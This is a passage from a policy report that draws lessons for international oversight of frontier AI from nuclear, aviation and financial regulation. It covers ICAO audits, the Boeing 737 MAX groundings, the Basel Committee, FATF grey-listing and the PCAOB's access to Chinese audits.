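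Microsoft hosted a workshop on the question with specialists in nuclear power, aviation and finance. Its *Global Governance* (2024) concluded that asking which functions AI needs was more useful than asking which institution to copy. Microsoft has an interest in how governments answer, but the advice is sensible, and the two sides of the IAEA show why.

| | Nuclear safety | Nuclear safeguards | Frontier AI |
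|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | National regulators, who also review one another | IAEA inspectors | Companies, outside evaluators and national authorities |
| What they check | Plants, and the regulators themselves | Material and sites | Mostly models and company procedures |
| What changes, and how fast | Reactors, which run for decades | Stocks of material, which inspectors can measure | Models, which companies replace within months |
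| How outsiders notice a failure | Radiation can cross borders, and neighbours can measure it | Missing material or traces of secret work | Often only from a company's logs |

Regulators' legal powers are a more important difference between nuclear power and AI than private ownership, since TEPCO was a private company and private companies run many American reactors. Every country that belongs to the Convention requires nuclear operators to have a licence, so the regulators who meet in Vienna can all stop a plant from operating. Most AI safety authorities have no such power over AI models. Countries could still hold peer reviews, but the reviewers would keep finding that the authorities lacked this power.

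Speed is a harder problem. Countries in the Convention normally meet every three years, though the pandemic once stretched the gap to six, and their next meeting is in April 2029. A three-year cycle is reasonable for reviewing a country's laws and the independence of its regulator, which change slowly in AI too. AI models change faster, so for them the authorities would need something more like the 1986 accident-warning treaty, with a duty to contact one another within hours or days.

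## What can be learned from aviation regulators?

Aviation regulators face tougher checks than nuclear ones. An international agency audits and scores almost every country's regulator, and authorities in large markets restrict airlines from countries whose regulators do badly. Trager and colleagues modelled their International AI Organization partly on this system. The aviation system has pushed weak regulators to improve, but it did not stop the American regulator, and the many others that relied on its judgement, from approving the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

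### Standards that states may decline

Governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, under the Chicago Convention of 1944. It has 193 members. An airliner may land in five countries in a week, and none wants to inspect the aircraft and examine the pilots from scratch. Under Article 33 of the Convention, each member therefore recognises the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the aircraft's home country, if that country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards.

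ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. A proposal for a new one often follows an accident. Experts from governments and industry draft the text, a 19-member technical commission reviews it, and a council of 36 states votes on it. This usually takes about two years. Members can then block the standard if more than half of them object. SKYbrary's *ICAO Amendment Process* reports that this had never happened up to its publication. The standard normally starts to apply about eight months after the vote.

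A single country can also opt out of a standard. *Making SARPs*, by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, explains that ICAO expects members to follow its standards, but under Article 38 a country that can't or won't notifies ICAO of the difference. For example, ICAO bars pilots over 65 from flying airliners internationally. A country with no age limit can declare a difference, but other countries may still keep its older pilots out of their airspace.

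Letting members declare where they depart from a common standard would suit an AI body whose members disagree about details. A country that gave developers 30 days to report a break-in, when the standard was 15, could say so openly instead of staying out or pretending to comply. The other members would know not to rely on it for early warnings.

However, this system depends on countries declaring their differences from the standards. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. A country that has declared no differences may be following every standard, or it may not have checked whether it is.

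### Scoring a regulator

ICAO began auditing national aviation regulators, not airlines, in 1999 and had audited those of 187 countries by the start of 2025. Member governments, including those of China and the United States, lend ICAO many of its auditors. Before a visit, the country sends ICAO information about its aviation system. The auditors then work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight. The table gives the average scores of 159 countries.

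| Element | What the auditors look for | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Authority | An agency with clear duties and enough people and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
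| Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing | Checks before an airline or pilot starts work | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance | Planned inspections afterwards | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety issues | Timely repairs, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Over ten years, countries' scores for the qualifications of their aviation safety staff rose by almost 15 points, but their scores for resolving safety issues rose by only two. It seems to be much easier to train inspectors than to get companies to fix what the inspectors find. An AI body that reviewed only its members' laws would not check whether safety problems get fixed, which is what regulators find hardest.

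If a country fails an audit question, it must send ICAO a corrective plan. ICAO closes the case only after checking evidence that the country has fixed the problem. It can check a new law from its headquarters, but it usually has to send a team to see whether inspections are taking place.

The country's score is

satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

Suppose a country doesn't design or build aircraft, so only 740 questions apply to it, and 666 of its answers are satisfactory. It scores 90%, far above the world average of about 69%. But if 45 of its 74 failures are among 60 questions on surveillance, it scores only 25% there, which could mean that its inspectors hardly ever visit an airline even though its laws are excellent.

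A single failure can be even easier to miss. If the country passed every question except one, it would score 99.9%, yet that failure could be letting an airline fly without meeting the minimum safety requirements.

ICAO deals with this partly by calculating a separate score for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues combined, and another for the questions that matter most to safety. It can also declare a "significant safety concern" when a country lets someone operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO gives the details to every member so that each can decide what to do. According to ICAO (2025), nine such concerns remained open in six countries at the end of 2024: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

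An international AI body would need a similar way to warn its members of a serious failure. An authority might have good laws and skilled staff but still let a developer test a model's hacking skills without checking that the test machines were offline. The body should tell other members about that immediately, whatever the authority's total score.

Published scores also need to be trustworthy. *Surfing ICAO's USOAP CMA online database* (Bills, 2025) compares printouts of countries' scores for accident investigation. The Dutch score fell from 72.7% in September 2022 to 6.9% in April 2023, and was back at 68.6% by December 2024. Throughout this period, the last audit of the Netherlands that ICAO listed was from 2008. ICAO had changed how it displayed results for countries with overseas territories, but Bills found that this did not explain all the shifts in scores. He could prove the scores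 had shifted only because he had kept the printouts. An AI body could easily avoid this problem by publishing every old score with its date and the reason for any change.

### When large markets act

ICAO's members can stop an airline from flying, though ICAO itself cannot. After a Colombian airliner crashed near New York in 1990, investigators questioned how the United States checked foreign airlines, according to Fodor's. In 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started its own assessments of foreign regulators.

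According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team usually visits a country for a week and checks the same eight elements as ICAO. A country that meets ICAO's standards on all eight gets Category 1. A country that fails on even one gets Category 2, however well it does on the others. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add flights or start selling seats jointly with US airlines.

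The EU can ban a single airline or all of a country's airlines. Its decisions draw on inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports as well as ICAO's audits, a former Italian regulator told the Flight Safety Foundation. Judging airlines separately is fairer to a careful airline with a weak regulator, but it requires the EU to collect evidence about individual airlines.

Thailand experienced all three systems. ICAO audited it in January 2015 and found 33 significant safety concerns, according to a chronology by the country's aviation authority, CAAT (2017). At first, ICAO told only governments about them. By late March, Japan had blocked new flights from Thailand, and Thai AirAsia X, NokScoot and Asia Atlantic Airlines had to cancel services, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015). ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an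 SSC against Thailand* (2015) reported that South Korea, China, Singapore, Australia and Cambodia also took measures against Thai charter airlines that year.

ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its public website on 18 June 2015. The EU updated its own list a week later but did not ban Thai Airways, the national airline, according to Payload Asia (2015). The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 that December. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) gives a shortage of technical officers as one reason for the downgrade.

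The Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new authority, brought in British experts and made every international airline apply for a new certificate. ICAO lifted the red flag in October 2017, after another visit. By then eleven airlines had their new certificates (CAAT, 2017). Twelve others could not fly abroad (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Airfinance Journal*, 2017).

Thailand took much longer to regain its American rating. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024, listed 36 problems and restored Category 1 on 22 April 2025, according to CAAT (2025). ch-aviation's *FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025) noted that no airline was flying between the two countries at the time. The low rating could keep Thai airlines from opening new routes but did not disrupt existing ones, whereas the restrictions in Japan and South Korea grounded flights that people had booked. This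 may help explain why the red flag lasted just over two years and the American downgrade more than nine, although the pandemic also occurred during the downgrade.

The Thai case suggests that an AI body could rely on its members to act on its findings if it informed them quickly and the country under review needed their markets. The responses also varied sensibly. Japan stopped new flights but let existing ones continue, and the EU looked at the airline as well as its regulator.

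### Do the scores predict crashes?

Studies have found that countries with better aviation oversight have lower death rates. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that countries that complied more with ICAO's standards had lower death rates in commercial aviation. The result was statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in a paper with the same title, again found a relationship, using negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events. Death rates also varied with countries' GDP and population.

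*Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, covers airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and takes account of their finances and management. Airlines based in countries with stricter regulations and stronger law enforcement had better safety records, but so did those in countries with better airports and other infrastructure. A government that runs a good regulator probably does many other things well, so none of these studies shows that raising a country's audit score would by itself prevent crashes.

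ICAO also points out that fatal accidents have fallen since its audits began, even though traffic has grown. It credits better technology and other measures as well as the audits, and their effects are hard to separate. Countries do not always improve between audits. ICAO compared 89 repeat audits from the past decade with the audits before them and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15.

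Crashes are so rare that a country's own record says little about its regulator. In 2021 there were 1.93 accidents per million departures worldwide. A country with 50,000 departures a year and an average accident rate would therefore expect about 0.48 accidents in five years. If accidents happen independently, the chance of having none is

e^(−0.48), or about 62%.

If the country were twice as dangerous, it would still have a 38% chance of going five years without an accident, so ICAO has good reason to examine regulators directly instead of waiting for crashes.

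AI authorities have an even harder task. Aviation regulators know how many flights take off, and they investigate almost every serious accident. Nobody has a comparable count of how often people use AI agents for risky tasks, and companies may not notice a break-in for months. If one country reported ten AI incidents and another reported two, the first might simply be better at finding them.

### The aircraft that everyone accepted

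An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model, the regulator in its home country must also approve the design. Regulators in other countries then validate that approval, usually under agreements that let them concentrate on a few parts of the design and accept the home regulator's work on the rest. This saves them from repeating years of tests.

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, a long-standing practice in American aviation. Foreign regulators relied on the FAA, so they were also relying heavily on Boeing.

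The danger came from new software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software used only one sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but FAA officials did not fully understand the change, and the pilot manuals did not mention the system. Brazil's regulator had done its own evaluation of the aircraft and listed MCAS among the differences pilots needed to know about, so at least one independent check found something useful.

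On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated internally that the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing a year later. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157.

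China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Indonesia followed the same day. The FAA, the regulator that knew the aircraft best, told other regulators that it still considered it airworthy. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU grounded or banned it anyway. Canada did so on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested a similarity to the Lion Air crash, and the FAA followed a few hours later.

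The other regulators could act quickly because they had kept the power to ground the aircraft when they accepted the FAA's approval. An agreement on mutual recognition for AI should let each authority keep the same power. If an authority learned that a model was attacking hospitals in its country, it should be able to block the model immediately, without first persuading the authority that had approved it.

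The FAA then asked regulators abroad to help examine what had gone wrong. Experts from nine foreign regulators, including those of China, the EU, Brazil and Indonesia, joined American officials in a review, which reported in October 2019. They found that Boeing's documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete system and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge Boeing's work properly. Just over 40 FAA staff were overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The reviewers also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of those employees.

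Foreign regulators became less willing to accept the FAA's findings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) insisted on approving Boeing's repairs itself, widened its review to other flight controls and flew its own tests. It allowed the aircraft to return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and required some additional procedures for pilots. EASA also said it would examine future American designs more closely. China did not approve the repairs until December 2021. In the United States, Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

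Mutual recognition survived, however, and EASA still accepts most of the FAA's work because it lacks the resources to repeat all of it. It now examines more closely anything that is new, complicated or critical to safety. AI authorities could divide their effort in the same way. They might accept another country's audit of a developer's record-keeping but run their own tests when the developer gives a model new tools or weakens a safeguard.

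### What AI can borrow

An AI body could make members declare where they differ, and warn them of a dangerous gap, without an accident database or a treaty like the Chicago Convention. The 737 MAX case also strengthens the argument for sharing the reasons behind a decision, including an authority's own estimates of the risk. A foreign regulator that had seen the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes might have grounded the aircraft before the second crash.

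The body should also avoid spending nearly all its time on weak authorities. ICAO plans its audits partly according to a country's previous results, which is a sensible way to use scarce auditors. According to Bills, ICAO's public database still listed 2007 as the year of its last audit of the United States in July 2024. But a leading regulator's mistakes can spread to everyone who relies on it, so the countries with the most advanced AI developers should be among the first the body reviews.

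Aviation regulation relies on stable designs, which makes this part of it harder to apply to AI. Regulators first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the FAA treated the MAX as a new version of it. Because designs last this long, ICAO can take two years over a standard, which would be too slow for tests of frontier models. Even in aviation, the MAX's problems started when Boeing changed a familiar product and the FAA did not look closely enough at the change, and AI developers change their products every few weeks.

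## What can be learned from financial regulators?

Bank regulators have worked together since 1975 in a committee with no treaty, no inspectors and no power to impose fines. The committee is the closest precedent for a forum of AI authorities. Other financial bodies have applied more pressure, by naming countries with weak controls on money laundering or by threatening to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. These arrangements changed many countries' laws but did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

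### A committee without a treaty

On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. Herstatt never delivered the dollars, as *The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II* (2007) recounts. Central bank governors discussed the failure in Basel, Switzerland, twelve days later, according to the *Report on the BIS Governors' Meeting* (Wallich, 1974). By the end of the year the governors of ten rich countries had set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

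Central bank governors asked the Basel Committee to explore an early warning system for international financial crises. Its members discussed such a system at all five meetings in 1975 but were unwilling to build it, according to Goodhart's *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* (2011). AI authorities may be similarly reluctant to share warnings. Regulators who hesitate to tell their foreign counterparts that a domestic bank looks weak would probably also hesitate to tell them that their country's leading AI developer has lost control of a model.

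The members did agree that year on whether the authority in a bank's home country, the one in the host country, or both should supervise the bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* explains that they called the agreement a "concordat" to make clear that it did not have the force of a treaty. An AI forum could start with a similar document. In the hospital case, it would settle which authority questions the developer and which deals with the data centre.

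The Basel Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States and China. Members decide by consensus, and each sends a representative senior enough to commit their institution. The public normally has 90 days to comment on a draft standard. The committee states in its charter (Basel Committee, 2018) that its decisions "do not have legal force", but members promise to put its standards into their own law by an agreed date and may set stricter rules. American regulators adopt the standards by publishing a draft rule and considering comments on it, while the EU passes legislation.

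The committee's first big standard dealt with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. Under the 1988 accord, known as Basel I, a large international bank had to satisfy

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

Suppose a bank had lent $100 million to companies and $100 million to home buyers, and held $100 million of German government bonds. The accord counted the company loans at 100% of their value, the home loans at 50% and the bonds at zero, so the bank's risk-weighted assets were $150 million and it needed at least $12 million of capital.

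The United States and Britain agreed on a common approach in January 1987, and Japan soon joined them, which put pressure on the other members of the Basel Committee. The committee published a draft that December and the final accord seven months later. By September 1993 it had confirmed that the large international banks of its member countries met the accord's minimum. Nearly every other country with such banks also adopted the rule, according to the committee's own history. The standard was simple and had the backing of the countries with the largest markets, and it spread quickly without a treaty.

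The bank supervisors on the Basel Committee could already give orders to banks, a power that most AI safety authorities lack over AI developers. Once the committee's members had agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8%, they could usually enforce it.

### Grades for national rules

Since 2012 the committee has checked whether members keep their promises. A team of supervisors from other members compares each part of a country's rules with the standard and grades it as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The committee publishes the result.

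The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall. It divides the Basel rules into 14 parts. The EU was compliant with eight and largely compliant with four. It was materially non-compliant with one, mainly because of how it treated loans to companies and governments. It was non-compliant with the last because it exempted some derivatives from a charge that protects banks if the other party to a contract becomes less creditworthy. The think tank Bruegel criticized the EU in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*.

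An earlier draft of this verdict had already "touched a raw nerve" in Brussels, according to Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules*. But the grade carried no penalty, and the EU kept the exemption for derivatives when it revised its banking law in 2024. Evidently, a large member can accept a bad grade to keep a rule it cares enough about.

In the United States, two parts were materially non-compliant for a different reason. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) explains that after the 2008 crisis Congress barred banking rules from referring to credit ratings, which the Basel standards relied on. The regulators could not fix the non-compliance themselves. Reviewers of AI authorities would often face the same problem, so they should address some recommendations to legislatures.

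Grades have more effect on smaller problems. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that assessors found 98 flaws in members' rules and that national authorities dealt with most of them, although some countries were slow. In December 2025 Britain was graded "largely compliant" on two standards, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). The Basel Committee expects to publish its next reports on China, the EU and the United States in the second quarter of 2027. The United States and China therefore both let foreign officials grade their banking rules, though they now cooperate on little else. Russia is an exception, as the committee has not updated its information on the country since September 2021.

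The assessors review the rules but not how supervisors apply them, so a country could get the top grade without enforcing its rules.

### Seventeen banks, one portfolio

From 1996, the committee let banks use their own statistical models to calculate part of their capital requirement, if their supervisors approved. In 2013, it tested how much the results varied by having 17 banks in nine countries calculate the capital they would need to hold against the same hypothetical investments.

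The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports how much capital banks calculated they would need for identical investments. For the most varied portfolio, the results ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so one bank would have needed about three times as much capital as another. The average was €14.3 million and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was €3.8 million, or 26% of the average.

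Most of the spread in the banks' answers came from choices that the rules left to them, such as how many years of market data to use. In the most common type of model, giving every bank the same assumptions on three such choices removed about a third of the variation. Differences in supervisors' strictness mattered less. Each supervisor multiplies the output of a bank's main risk models by a factor of at least three, and some used higher factors than others. When the committee set every factor to three, the lowest and highest answers stayed the same.

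Teams of supervisors from several countries then visited six of the banks to ask how their models worked, without trying to decide which bank was right. The committee also thought some variety was healthy, because banks that all used the same model could make the same mistake, leaving the financial system less stable.

AI authorities could run a similar exercise on companies' safety frameworks. They could send every frontier developer the same file on an imaginary model, including its test scores, its safeguards and a few worrying logs, and ask whether the company would release it. If one developer would release the model with no extra protection and another would not release it at all, this would show that their frameworks were not equivalent, even if the texts looked similar. The exercise would cost little and would not reveal anyone's real model.

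### Reviewing a country, or a single bank

The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009, covers the whole financial system, not only banks, and has no legal power over its members. The board conducts two kinds of peer review, which the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner describes in a chapter of Microsoft's collection of case studies. In a thematic review, the board examines one subject in all member countries. In a country review, it examines one member, often to see what the government did about problems that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank had found.

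Switzerland had a country review after Credit Suisse, its second-largest bank, collapsed in March 2023. In 2024, the reviewers recommended that the government give its financial regulator more staff and stronger powers to intervene early. A thematic review might suit an AI forum better as a first project. After the break-ins of 2026, for example, the forum could have asked all its members how they check that developers run their hacking tests offline.

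A supervisory college brings together the authorities that oversee a single multinational bank in different countries. They meet regularly, and the home supervisor usually chairs. A small core group handles the most sensitive matters, and a wider group includes countries where the bank has less business. The members compare findings, plan inspections together and prepare for an emergency, under written confidentiality agreements. In the EU, the members must also try to agree on how much capital the bank needs.

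Meetings between regulators are not enough if none of them is responsible for the whole company. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its holding company in Luxembourg and a major subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, but ran much of its business from London. Supervisors formed a college for it in the late 1980s, but none of them oversaw the entire group, and its managers continued a huge fraud until regulators in several countries closed the bank in July 1991. A year later, the Basel Committee published minimum standards for supervising international banking groups.

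### A college for one AI developer

Suppose authorities formed a college for the American developer in the hospital case. The US testing centre and the EU AI Office could co-chair it, because the centre is in the developer's home country and only the AI Office can demand documents. The British institute would join the core group because of its skill in testing. California would join because it receives incident reports, but it would have to take part informally. Japan, South Korea and other countries with many users could belong to the wider group.

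| Business at each meeting | What the authorities would do |
|---|---|
| Coming releases | Agree who will test which abilities, and on what date |
| Recent tests | Explain any large differences between their results |
| Incidents and near misses | Compare what the company has told each of them |
| Audit findings | Check which repairs are overdue |
| Emergency plan | Update the telephone numbers, and practise once a year |

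The developer would attend the first half of the meeting, and the authorities would then talk alone. Afterwards they would send it one letter with their joint concerns. Each authority would still make its own decisions, so the AI Office could fine the developer even if the British authority disagreed.

The authority in the hospital's country might have learned months before the break-in that auditors had found weak controls on the developer's internal agents. A developer that had given European and American authorities conflicting accounts would soon have to explain the discrepancy.

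If the colleges for six developers each met quarterly, there would be 24 meetings a year. Even a small authority could manage that if lawyers and policy staff attended most of them. A bigger weakness is that each college covers only one company, so separate colleges for Anthropic, Meta and Google might have missed the contractor's error that affected all three. The forum's permanent staff would need to compare findings from all the colleges.

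### Public lists of weak countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, and regional bodies extend its reviews to most of the world. Like the Basel Committee, it cannot make law. Trager and colleagues borrowed from the FATF for their plan to certify countries' AI regulation.

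FATF's reviews, called mutual evaluations, produce two sets of ratings. One set covers how well a country's laws and powers meet FATF's 40 recommendations. The other covers how well its system works in practice, judged on 11 outcomes. For this second set, assessors visit the country and ask for evidence such as investigations, convictions and confiscated money. A country can therefore get high ratings for its laws but low ratings for how it uses them.

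If the results are poor, the country usually gets a year to improve. FATF may then put it on a public "grey list" of countries that are under increased monitoring and have to complete a plan. The most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a separate "black list", and FATF asks governments to take stronger measures against them.

South Africa went through the whole process. FATF published its evaluation in October 2021 and found weaknesses in all 11 outcomes and in half of the 40 recommendations. Parliament rushed two major laws through by the end of 2022. FATF put the country on the grey list in February 2023 anyway, because the government still had to show results, including more investigations of serious money laundering. South Africa completed its 22 tasks and left the list in October 2025.

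Listing works mainly through banks, which check customers from a listed country more closely, charge them more or stop dealing with them. Economists disagree about how much money this keeps out:

- Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.
- Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records of international bank payments. They found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but sent about as many as before.
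- Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect of blacklisting on international bank flows.

The IMF estimate is surprisingly large. Countries often get onto the list when their institutions are already in trouble, which might itself scare investors away, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Listing does seem to hurt some countries, but its average effect is uncertain.

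The effect on legislation is clearer. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely than others to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to FATF's standard. Governments may act because they fear losing investment, even if the loss would turn out to be small.

Better laws do not necessarily reduce crime, however. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had trouble getting results. Critics argue that the system rewards paperwork. They say that governments pass model laws and banks file vast numbers of reports, but criminals keep most of their money. FATF added the ratings for effectiveness in 2013 partly to answer this criticism, and comparing them with the ratings for laws at least shows the gap between laws and results.

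The standards are harder on poorer countries. These countries have fewer officials to write new rules and answer assessors, and their people depend more on money from relatives abroad, which becomes slower or more expensive to send when banks withdraw. Some governments have also used the standards as an excuse to restrict charities. In 2024 FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and it now normally leaves the least developed countries off the list unless they pose a significant risk.

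FATF has treated powerful countries more leniently. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying companies' real owners, but did not add it to the list of countries with weak controls against money laundering. An AI body would quickly lose credibility if it listed Kenya for lacking a reporting law but ignored the lack of a federal one in the United States.

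### Getting into Chinese audit files

The United States and China argued for years over whether American inspectors could examine Chinese auditors. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. It inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. More than 50 jurisdictions let its inspectors in. China refused, citing its sovereignty and the risk to state secrets, even though many large Chinese companies were raising money from American investors.

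A 2013 agreement on sharing documents for investigations did not give the inspectors regular access. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress responded that December with a law that barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the limit to two years.

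About 200 Chinese companies were at risk. On 26 August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could see complete files, though some personal information was view-only. They could also interview the auditors, with Chinese officials helping to arrange this.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. The access was real enough for the inspectors to find serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. A year later the board fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million over cheating on internal training tests.

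The case is encouraging for audits between rivals, but China had already removed some of the most difficult files. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The inspectors were also checking whether accountants had done their job, which is much less sensitive than how an AI developer trains its models.

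The rules of access would still suit a peer review of AI authorities. Reviewers could read the most sensitive case files on site, with officials from the host country present. They could work in a place both sides accept, as the Americans did in Hong Kong. The threat behind the agreement is harder to copy because it depended on Chinese companies wanting American investors' money.

### What the bank rules missed

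Under Basel I, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a sound company as for one to a shaky company. The committee spent almost six years on a more precise replacement, Basel II, and published it in 2004. Basel II let banks use their own models for much more of the calculation of required capital.

The precision was partly an illusion. When calculating how much capital it needed, a bank with permission to use its own credit models could count top-rated mortgage securities at as little as 7% of their value. It could therefore need only $560,000 of capital for $100 million of these securities, and a loss of 0.56% would wipe that out. Many of them lost far more when American house prices fell. Lehman Brothers reported a main capital ratio of about 11%, well above the minimum, shortly before it failed in September 2008. The Basel Committee's history acknowledges that investors stopped believing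 the ratios.

Basel II was only partly to blame for the 2008 financial crisis, since many banks were just beginning to apply it and most American ones were still using versions of Basel I. But neither accord limited a bank's total borrowing or required it to hold enough cash for a panic. Countries had harmonised their rules thoroughly, which spread these gaps around the world. The committee added rules on both in Basel III, which it agreed in 2010.

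Researchers disagree about how much banks shaped Basel II. Ranjit Lall, who later worked with Trager on the AI proposal, argued in 2012 that large international banks reached the regulators early and won rules that let them hold less capital, while smaller banks arrived too late. Kevin Young found in a study of the lobbying that same year that banks with good access to regulators often did not get what they wanted. Skinner makes the more modest criticism, in the Microsoft collection, that the public cannot easily find out who sits on the working groups and so cannot judge the members' interests.

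AI regulators face the same temptation to rely on companies' own models of risk, because the companies understand their systems best. The danger would be greater in an industry authority modelled on FINRA, since the companies would write the rules. A forum could publish the names of everyone in its working groups. It could also limit how far a company's own assessment may reduce its obligations. The Basel Committee set such a limit in 2017, when it decided that a bank's models could not push its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

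Members were supposed to apply the 2017 reforms by January 2023. By the end of September 2025, the new credit risk rules were in effect in around 80% of jurisdictions, but the market risk rules were in effect in fewer than 40%, according to the Basel Committee (2025). *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reported that only about a third had put every revised standard fully into effect. By March 2026, about three-quarters had implemented the reforms or were about to, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

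The United States was among the countries that lagged behind. Its regulators proposed rules in July 2023 and met a loud public campaign against them, with billboards across the country (Blundell, *Splintering of the international capital framework*). They issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026 (Forvis Mazars, *Basel III*). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that it contained no deadline, which made it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work.

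This delay led the EU to postpone its own market-risk rules to 2027, largely because it did not want its banks to face stricter requirements than American banks. This is the problem in the game between two regulators, where each hesitates to be strict alone. The Basel Committee could tell every member exactly how far the others had got, but here that information gave the EU a reason to wait.

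## Would states join and comply?

In September 2026, 20 governments and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. The United States and China did not sign. That same week they agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but President Trump still opposes global rules. A body founded soon would have plenty of willing members, but probably not the two countries where most frontier developers are based.

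### Two declarations

The September text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on the Finnish president's website on 21 September. Its signatories made three requests:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
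- UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The third request is close to the Venice proposal. It would also require governments to meet if a model were sufficiently dangerous, though not to take any action.

Most of the signatories were heads of state or government, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. Five of the Network's ten members signed, which suggests that many governments already doing joint tests want something stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were missing, as were the two leaders. She counted 21 countries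 a day after the Finnish list came out. Other leaders can still endorse the text.

Britain, France and Japan did sign a second text seven weeks later. President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video, and the result was the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories made three commitments:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.
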